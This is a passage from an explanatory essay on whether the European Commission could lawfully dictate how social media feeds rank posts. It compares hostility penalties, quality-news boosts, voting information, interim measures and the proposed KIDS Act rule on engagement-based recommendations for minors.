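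An order to penalise hostile posts would be much harder to defend. Lawful political criticism has particularly strong protection, and since 1976 the European Court of Human Rights has held that freedom of expression covers statements that offend, shock or disturb. No EU law defines hostility, so the Commission would have to choose a definition or approve a company's. A classifier would then apply that definition to millions of posts and make more errors in some languages than in others.

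The penalty might also fail the test of necessity. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, newest-first order reduced animosity towards the other party about as much as moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom did. If that result held on real platforms, the Commission would have a less restrictive alternative that doesn't judge any post by its content. The benefit measured in field experiments is also small. A platform may still choose a hostility penalty, but the choice would no longer really be voluntary if the Commission threatened a fine for any other.

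The narrower the penalty, the easier it is to defend. Threats are usually illegal already, so reducing the spread of probable threats against candidates while moderators review them would enforce existing law. This would help the councillors in the earlier scenario with threats, but not with lawful insults.

Boosting quality news doesn't directly penalise anyone's post, but a feed has limited places, so lifting one outlet pushes something else down. Someone also has to decide which outlets qualify. If the Commission chose them, it would be promoting journalists who report on it. Criteria such as a published corrections policy or disclosed ownership are less political, but they favour established newsrooms over a local blogger who does good work alone.

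The legal precedents for prominence come from legislation. EU audiovisual law allows member states to ensure that services of general interest are easy to find, for example on a smart television. The Commission would have trouble deriving a similar privilege for social feeds from Article 35 alone. It has a stronger case for the official voting information that its election guidelines recommend, because the date of an election and the address of a polling station are facts, and showing them to everyone doesn't favour a party.

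| Order | Depends on what a post says? | Main legal weakness | Likely position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on repetition of any theme | Only to sort posts by theme | Justifying the number | Defensible, especially for minors |
| Lower weight on replies | No | Harms useful discussion too | Defensible with evidence of an effect |
| Penalty for hostile posts | Yes | No legal definition, and milder alternatives | Doubtful |
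| Boost for quality news | Depends on the source | Choice of outlets | Would need legislation |
| Prominent voting information | Yes, but limited to official facts | Few | Defensible |

The courts haven't ruled on any of these orders for a social media feed, so the last column is a judgement about how existing principles would apply.

### The case for broader powers

Some people think these limits leave the public too exposed. A platform already decides which lawful posts millions of people see, mainly for commercial reasons. If a public authority is forbidden to intervene, the feed still isn't neutral, because a company that voters can't remove chooses what appears in it.

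European law has accepted much more detailed rules for broadcasters. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the withdrawal of a television channel's licence for repeatedly breaking rules on political balance in its news. Supporters of stronger rules can argue that a feed with more viewers than any channel should have similar duties. The comparison is imperfect because a broadcaster chooses and produces its programmes, while a platform carries posts by people who have not agreed to be balanced. Moldova's parliament had also written the duty into law before the regulator enforced it.

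If a feed distorts an election campaign, a fine three years later comes too late to affect the vote. The DSA lets the Commission order interim measures during an investigation when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users, and Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that the Commission could have considered them for TikTok. In an election, the least intrusive use of this power might be to make a platform restore its previous ranking for a few weeks, if there was good evidence that an update had gone wrong. The Commission could do this without classifying any posts, but it wouldn't help if the previous ranking had the same fault.

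Broader powers would put lawful political speech at risk, because the Commission is a political body that would write the rule, investigate the company and set the fine. A future Commission with different politics would inherit those powers, and people who trust the present one to define hostility might not trust its successor. A law passed by the European Parliament and member states' governments would at least have to survive public debate, and a court could check it before a company had to obey a vague demand.

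The EU has begun to do this for minors. A European Parliament committee has called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors and on recommendations based on profiling them, according to SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures*. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the proposal would turn some of the recommendations on minors into binding rules, including rules on recommender systems. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

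Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired one provision, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. This would give the Commission the clear legal basis it lacks for many demands about ranking, but the word "solely" could make the provision much less effective. A platform might calculate 99% of a video's score from viewing time and likes and 1% from the topics a child had chosen. Unless the final law sets a minimum for explicit signals or a limit on repetition, that platform could argue that it complied while hardly changing the child's feed.
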